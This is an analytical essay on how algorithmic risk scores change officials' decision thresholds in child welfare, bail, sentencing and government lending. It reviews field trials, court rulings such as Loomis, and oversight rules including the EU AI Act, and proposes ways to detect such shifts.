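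Scores in the middle of the range got little attention. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described middling scores as "useless". McLaughlin and Spiess's neutral answer would work only if people treated it this way. The workers could have agreed on a threshold for the predicted chance of removal, which was shown beside the score, but the transcripts contain no sign that any team did.

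The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, both towards intervening. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered the fact that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a worker saw a score of 20, no longer felt comfortable leaving a sexual abuse allegation without follow-up, and contacted colleagues who were already dealing with the family.

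In the first of these cases, the score added no new evidence about the cuts. It may have raised the team's estimate of the danger or made them less willing to accept the same uncertainty. In another meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision "because of the score", which suggests that concern about blame is a third influence. Two cases are too few to establish a tendency, but Eiermann and colleagues note that they match the main results of the Douglas County trial, which three of these researchers reported in 2025. In that trial, workers with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no more likely to investigate low-risk ones.

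### Better decisions that don't follow the score

Another Colorado trial became known because an early version of its paper reported that workers who could see a risk score investigated fewer high-risk families and more low-risk ones. The current version, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), withdraws that finding, which came from including 544 children whose cases went to an overflow group that never consulted the tool. Without those children, the link between scores and investigations is almost the same whether or not teams could see the score.

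The corrected trial covers 4,681 children over 17 months. Each family was randomly assigned to have its scores shown to teams or hidden from them, and it kept that assignment if someone reported it again. Teams investigated about 30% of reports. Showing them the scores did not change that overall rate, and in both groups children with high scores were about as likely to be investigated as children with low scores.

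Yet the children seem to have been better off. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower in the group where teams could see scores, though this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (P = 0.046). Workers apparently made better choices about which families to investigate. Later harm was lower than in the comparison group among children whose cases they closed without an investigation, and investigators found injuries more often in the cases they did investigate.

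Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes from team meetings. Teams with scores were 4.3 percentage points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", and 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The researchers suggest that the score summed up the family's history, leaving workers more time to consider what had changed. If so, the score affected how workers saw the risk without making their decisions follow the score more closely.

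This is a problem for any study that uses the score as a substitute for perceived risk. Someone who plotted investigations against scores in this trial would see two nearly flat lines and conclude that the tool had made no difference. But the workers must have considered the current allegation when they estimated risk, which was not part of the score, and nobody recorded their estimates.

Two other recent studies found that decisions did change with the score, one for low-risk reports and the other for the highest-risk children. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared morning meetings in a western US county, where teams could see scores, with afternoon meetings, where a technical limitation prevented it. Across about 130,000 observations, access to scores reduced investigations of low-risk reports but did not reduce investigations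 of riskier ones. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw scores placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

| Study | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County trial | No rise in investigations | Slightly more investigations |
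| Grimon and Mills | Little change in investigations | Little change in investigations |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Fewer investigations | No clear change |
| Baron and colleagues | Little change | More foster care and services |

Where decisions changed, the gap between low- and high-scoring families widened. As in Virginia, better information alone could produce this. No study in the table found harsher decisions at every level of risk, as in Green and Chen's loan setting.

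Workers may have been unable to investigate more families overall. Grimon and Mills point out that legal, financial and time constraints may limit the number of investigations an agency can carry out. If a team can investigate only 30 of every 100 reports, it can't respond to greater worry about abuse by investigating 40, only by choosing a different 30. Albright contrasts this with bail, which a judge can set for as many defendants as she likes. A child welfare agency is therefore a poor place to look for risk aversion, even if its workers are risk averse.

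A score's influence also depends on when workers see it. Allegheny County (2024), which has used a screening tool since 2016, doesn't show the score to investigators or caseworkers once someone has decided to investigate, so it can't directly affect their later decisions about the family.

### Why the effects are often modest

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that the tools have had modest effects overall on decisions in practice. One explanation, from Eiermann and colleagues, is that the tool can change only a few decisions if professionals ignore middling scores and explain away the ones they disagree with, even in an agency where everyone consults it as instructed.

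Effects can also wear off. Judges in Virginia appeared to use their tool less over time, and the fall in low-risk investigations that Haim and Vaithianathan found came mostly in the first months. Green and Chen's participants each made 30 decisions in a single sitting, so their experiment measured only early reactions. A judge who sees scores every day for years may stop noticing them or come to treat them as routine. These responses would affect the decision rule differently, but either could explain the fading averages.

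Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions a good deal when legislators told them what to do at a given risk level. In Douglas County, workers saw the score at the end of their discussion, and it came with no instruction and left out the facts they cared about most. The authority behind a score and when people see it may matter more than its accuracy.

### What lenders' decisions can reveal

There is much less field evidence on lending, and little of it concerns competing goals. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar ran a randomised trial of credit scores in a bank's loan committees. The trial examined the committees' productivity and the loans' profitability, but not borrowers' needs, such as a low-income homeowner's need for a new roof.

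A commercial lender can measure both possible mistakes in money. Suppose a loan earns the bank $1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $4,000 if she defaults. The bank then loses money on average when the risk of default is above 1,000 / (1,000 + 4,000), or 20%. If loan officers who had risk scores began rejecting applicants whose risk they put at 15%, the bank could tell that they were being too cautious and calculate how much it was losing. A government programme has no agreed money value for leaving a roof unrepaired, so its managers couldn't make the same calculation from repayment records.

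No field study appears to have tested how scores affect officials who lend for a social purpose, so there is no field evidence to compare directly with Green and Chen's loan result, the larger of their two effects. A social lending programme might also work more like a child welfare agency than a bail court. If it has a fixed sum to lend each year and more applicants than it can fund, stricter officials would still lend the full sum, but to safer applicants, who tend to have higher incomes. The number of loans would look the same.

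## Why oversight policies miss the shift

Governments that use risk assessment tools usually rely on a human decision-maker as the main safeguard. They expect that person to notice when a score is wrong or leaves something out, and to adjust the decision. But if using the tool changes how much weight the person gives to risk, the safeguard itself has changed, and a check on whether the person can correct the tool may not reveal this.

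### What the policies require

Green, who ran the 2021 experiment with Chen, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world and sorted them by the kind of oversight they emphasise (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2022).

| Emphasis | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
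| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply when a loan officer reads a score, considers the application and decides for herself, even if the score has made her stricter. Green points out that people already make the final decision in most criminal justice and child welfare cases, so laws of this type do not affect those cases.

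The 14 policies that emphasise discretion include all ten documents Green collected on American criminal justice and child welfare tools. These policies stress that staff may depart from the score. A judge whose threshold for detention has fallen may use that freedom to jail people with low scores.

The seven policies that call for "meaningful" involvement are meant to stop officials from approving whatever the tool suggests. None defines the word, but Green finds three recurring conditions: the official must be able to disagree with the tool, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the tool. The last condition comes closest to covering a shift in the decision rule. Two European regulators tell reviewers to weigh a tool's advice alongside every other relevant consideration. But a judge can consider each defendant's job and children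 and still give those facts less weight than she did before using the tool.

Green argues that people are mostly bad at this kind of oversight because they can't tell good advice from bad. There is some evidence against this. For example, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that child welfare workers were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had distorted. Whoever is right, the decision rule can shift, because an official who catches every error may still change how much risk she accepts.

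### Two court rulings on scores that only inform

In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the sentence of a man who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The trial judge had mentioned his high score on the LSI-R, a risk and needs questionnaire, when sentencing him to six years with two suspended. The Supreme Court held that such tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. Judges could not treat a score as a reason in itself for a longer or shorter sentence, but they could use it when deciding matters such as whether to suspend part of one. The court trusted them to give the score "appropriate weight".

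Besides expecting scores to improve predictions, the Indiana court wrote that they could enhance a judge's "evaluation, weighing, and application of the other sentencing evidence". It therefore accepted that a score might affect how judges weigh other facts, but did not consider whether that effect could be harmful or how an appeals court would detect it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) set stricter limits. COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales, and the trial judge cited this when ruling out probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the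 scores.

Every report containing a COMPAS score must now warn Wisconsin judges of five things:

- The company keeps its method secret.
- The scores describe groups, not individuals.
- Some studies suggest that the tool overstates risk for minority offenders.
- Nobody had checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers did not design it for sentencing.

All five warnings are about the tool, and none mentions that reading a risk score might lead a judge to give risk more weight. The court did recognise that sentencing has other goals, and for that reason called risk tools a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence.

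The requirement for independent reasons can't reveal a shift either. In a borderline case, the same facts can support prison or probation. A judge who has come to care more about risk can still give lawful reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, which Loomis's judge cited. That judge also said the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score. This may be true, but the judge could be sure of it only by knowing how the score affected the decision, and participants in the 2021 experiment did not seem to notice such effects.

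Green considers the *Loomis* ruling contradictory, because a score that can't change any sentence is useless, and one that improves sentencing must change some. This goes a little too far, because the court allowed the score to be one factor among several, so it could tip a decision that the other facts would support either way. But a shift in the decision rule would also mainly affect these close cases, where the judge can always find independent reasons for the result.

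### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output.

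Automation bias is a different problem from a shift in the decision rule. An official with automation bias might accept a 60% risk score even though the file shows it is wrong. In Green and Chen's loan setting, the scores were mostly reassuring, but participants didn't approve more applicants in response. Warning them against relying too much on the tool would not have helped, and might have made them trust the low scores less and reject more people.

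Regulators would also find it hard to tell whether overseers are aware enough of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has set a clear standard for this or for when oversight is "effective". *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for placing the duty on providers without adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The same objection applies to shifts in the decision rule, because the company that built the tool can do little if a manager has made it clear that she wants fewer defaults.

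A lawyer could still argue that Article 14 covers such a shift, because its stated aim is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a court that jails more people at the same perceived risk affects their right to liberty. But an overseer could have every ability the article lists without anyone learning whether her decision rule had changed.

The Act applies these duties, at least in part, to both kinds of decision in the 2021 experiment. The high-risk uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include evaluating people's creditworthiness, assessing the risk of offending for law enforcement authorities, and helping judicial authorities apply the law to facts. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include credit scores that support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages, so a tool for government home-repair loans would probably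 count. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* lists a tool that criminal courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending, and says such a tool doesn't qualify for the Act's exemption for minor uses because it profiles people. A tool that predicts only missed court dates is harder to classify, since the entry on law enforcement refers to offending.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI inside products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

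### One refused loan

Suppose that a loan officer used to approve anyone whose risk of default she put below 50%, which means that she thought a default and a needless refusal were equally bad. After some months of reading scores, she approves only people below 33%. She now treats a default as twice as bad as a needless refusal, although neither she nor her manager has noticed. (These numbers are invented.)

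A homeowner applies for a $14,000 loan to repair her roof, and the tool shows a 60% risk of default. The loan officer knows which facts the tool uses and finds that the record leaves out the homeowner's second job, so she lowers her own estimate to 40%. She reads about the leak and considers the damage it will do to the house, but refuses the loan because 40% seems too risky. Before the agency had the tool, she would have approved an applicant with the same risk.

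| Requirement | What the officer did |
|---|---|
| A person makes the decision | She decided for herself |
| She can depart from the score | She replaced 60% with 40% |
| She understands the tool | She knew what it used and saw what was missing |
| She guards against automation bias | She checked the score and corrected it |
| She considers other relevant facts | She thought about the leak and the house |
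| She has reasons apart from the score | She cited the applicant's low income and existing debts |

An inspector who read this file would find careful work. The homeowner lost the loan because the officer's threshold fell from 50% to 33%, but the file doesn't record the threshold. Even if it did, one refusal couldn't show that the threshold had changed, because another officer might always have refused applicants at 40% risk. If the homeowner complained, the agency could truthfully answer that the officer had been free to approve the loan. Green similarly argues that oversight policies direct blame at front-line staff and away from the leaders who chose the tool.

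### Why the usual figures look normal

An accuracy audit compares a tool's predictions with what happened, so its result is the same whether officers reject people with a predicted risk above 50% or above 33%. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited Pennsylvania's new sentencing tool for validity, accuracy and fairness. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that the audit included projections that assumed judges would follow the tool completely. After the state introduced the tool in 2020, Pruss interviewed 15 judges and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. One called it "a non-thing". Because these judges paid the tool so little attention, they are not good evidence of a shift in the weight given to risk, but an audit that leaves out judges' behaviour would also miss such a shift.

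An agency could also audit its staff's own estimates of risk. In the loan experiment, this would have made the tool look even better, because participants' estimates improved, but it would not have detected that their decision rule became stricter.

Agencies can also count overrides. The Wisconsin court's opinion quotes the state's corrections department as expecting staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Suppose a loan agency expects the same, and its tool recommends rejecting 20 of every 100 applicants.

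| Per 100 applicants | First month | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool advises rejection, officer approves | 6 | 2 |
| Tool advises approval, officer rejects | 4 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Total rejections | 18 | 26 |

The override rate stays at 10% while rejections rise by almost half, so an agency would have to count overrides in each direction to see what had changed. Some of the guidance in Green's survey treats too much agreement with a tool as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Under that guidance, officers who began rejecting more people against the tool's advice would appear to be exercising better oversight. If a tool shows only a percentage, it gives no advice, so there are no overrides to count.

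In this invented agency, a reviewer could detect the shift from the total number of rejections. That would not have worked in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where total rejections barely changed even though they should have fallen once the estimates improved. Green and Chen needed a simulation to work out how far rejections should have fallen, and an agency's records don't contain that figure.

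The agency could run its old applications through the new tool and compare rejection rates at each score before and after adoption, which would be more informative than comparing total rejection rates. But the officers who decided the old cases never saw those scores and may have estimated the risks quite differently, so the comparison would mix changes in officers' risk estimates with changes in their decision rule.

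### Proof before adoption

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool before using it. In the first stage, an agency would publish a report explaining why the tool suits the decision and why its predictions are trustworthy. If people will make decisions with the tool, the report must also include experimental evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Developers would first test laypeople, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then the professionals who would use the tool. None of the 41 policies requires such a test.

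In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans, take comments and respond to them, as US federal agencies already do with new regulations.

Such a trial could miss a shift, depending on what it measures. Green mentions accurate predictions and fair decisions as common standards of improvement, and the loan tool would have met the first. To detect a shift, researchers would also have to collect risk estimates, as Green and Chen did, and compare decisions at the same estimated risk.

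A small agency would struggle to measure the effect of scores by comparing officers who see them with officers who do not, because officers differ so much in strictness. If they varied as much as participants did in the loan experiment, and ten saw scores while ten did not, this variation alone would typically create a gap of about 6 points between the groups, and the effect the agency would be looking for is only about 10 points. It would do better to have most officers decide one set of cases without scores and a later set with them. A few officers would never see scores, to show how much decisions change with practice alone.

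Green would generally keep algorithms out of decisions that require a lot of discretion, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithms help. This would prevent the shift, but officials would have to rely on their own estimates. Participants without scores overestimated defaults, and officials who did so to the same degree would also turn away good borrowers.

Public review can also miss the problem if nobody has run a trial. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission received more than 100 public testimonies about its tool between 2017 and 2019, nearly all negative. Critics objected mainly to racial bias, and probation officers to the extra work. The commission removed the most disputed features one at a time, then adopted what was left because a 2010 law required it to have a tool. Judges now see only "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. McLaughlin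 and Spiess's model suggests that hiding part of a score can reduce its influence on the decision rule, but judges in Pennsylvania saw so little information that many found no use for the tool.

### Checks and changes after adoption

An agency that already uses a tool could withhold the score in a random tenth of its cases and compare the results. Dane County's trial did much the same with half of its cases. But an officer who has become stricter after months of reading scores may be just as strict when she doesn't see one, so the comparison might show no difference. The agency could avoid this by withholding scores from whole offices instead of individual cases, ideally from the day it adopts the tool. It would also need some staff to estimate risk without making decisions, since two groups can reject the same share of cases while applying different rules.

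Another option is to have officers record a provisional decision before they see the score. Green cites evidence that this can improve how people use algorithms. It would also give the agency a record of every decision the score changed, and in which direction. As with the random tenth, though, the provisional decisions may gradually become stricter.

Written thresholds address the balance between goals more directly. If a loan programme's rules tell officers to approve anyone below a 50% risk unless they can give a specific reason to refuse, a supervisor can list the refusals below that line, including the homeowner's at 40%, and ask about them. Legislators could also debate the 50% figure, which they can't do with a threshold that an officer never states.

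A threshold has drawbacks too. If it applies to the tool's score, it turns the score into a recommendation, and officials may become reluctant to depart from it even for a good reason. A threshold also treats every case below it alike, even if the harsh decision would do far more harm in some of them. In Wisconsin, a rule that sent everyone above a certain COMPAS score to prison would plainly violate *Loomis*. Applying the threshold to officials' own risk estimates would avoid that conflict and create the record of perceived risk that courts lack. But officials would then have to write down an estimate in every case, which might make them think more about risk.

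An agency could also show officials the harm a harsh decision would do. Beside a defendant's 30% risk of missing court, the screen could show how long people in similar cases usually wait in jail and how many of them lose their jobs. A loan officer could see what usually happens to a house when the owner can't afford to fix the roof. If a score makes people stricter by drawing attention to only one of the two possible mistakes, information about the other should help.

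There seems to be no direct test of this remedy in pretrial or loan decisions. Rewording the score alone is unlikely to be enough, since wording made no overall difference to pretrial court workers' recommendations. Information about costs would at least add something new, but it could also make officials more lenient than anyone intended, so an agency should test it as carefully as it tests the score.

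### Whether the shift needs anyone's approval

Green and Chen's case for public approval starts from the fact that laws often give officials several goals without ranking them, so how officials balance those goals largely determines the policy in practice. A tool that changes this balance across a whole court system changes the policy without a legislative vote.

One reply is that lawmakers may have wanted this shift. A legislature that presumes release but allows judges to detain dangerous people probably expects judges to distinguish between low and high risk. The judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' study did this poorly, while participants in the pretrial experiment drew the distinction more sharply when they saw scores. On this view, the scores helped participants apply the law's policy more consistently.

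Nobody voted for the way judges weighed risk before the tools, either. Each judge already had her own threshold, usually unwritten, for how much risk justifies detention. Protecting those thresholds from any influence just because they came first would be odd. But differences between judges partly cancel out across a court, whereas a tool can push all the judges in the same direction at once. Its effect is therefore more like that of a new rule than of one more judge's opinion.

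This reply is much stronger for pretrial release than for loans. Participants in the loan setting became stricter with everyone, which works against the programme's purpose. Adopting a tool to improve predictions is not a decision to lend less at the same risk, even if Congress might want fewer defaults.

Even for pretrial release, a legislature that wants judges to pay more attention to risk may not want every consequence. In Green and Chen's simulation, the new rule reduced detention but widened the racial gap. Some legislators would accept that trade-off and others would not. They could make the choice openly, as Kentucky's legislators did when they chose more lenient bail in 2011, if an experiment had measured the effect before the vote.
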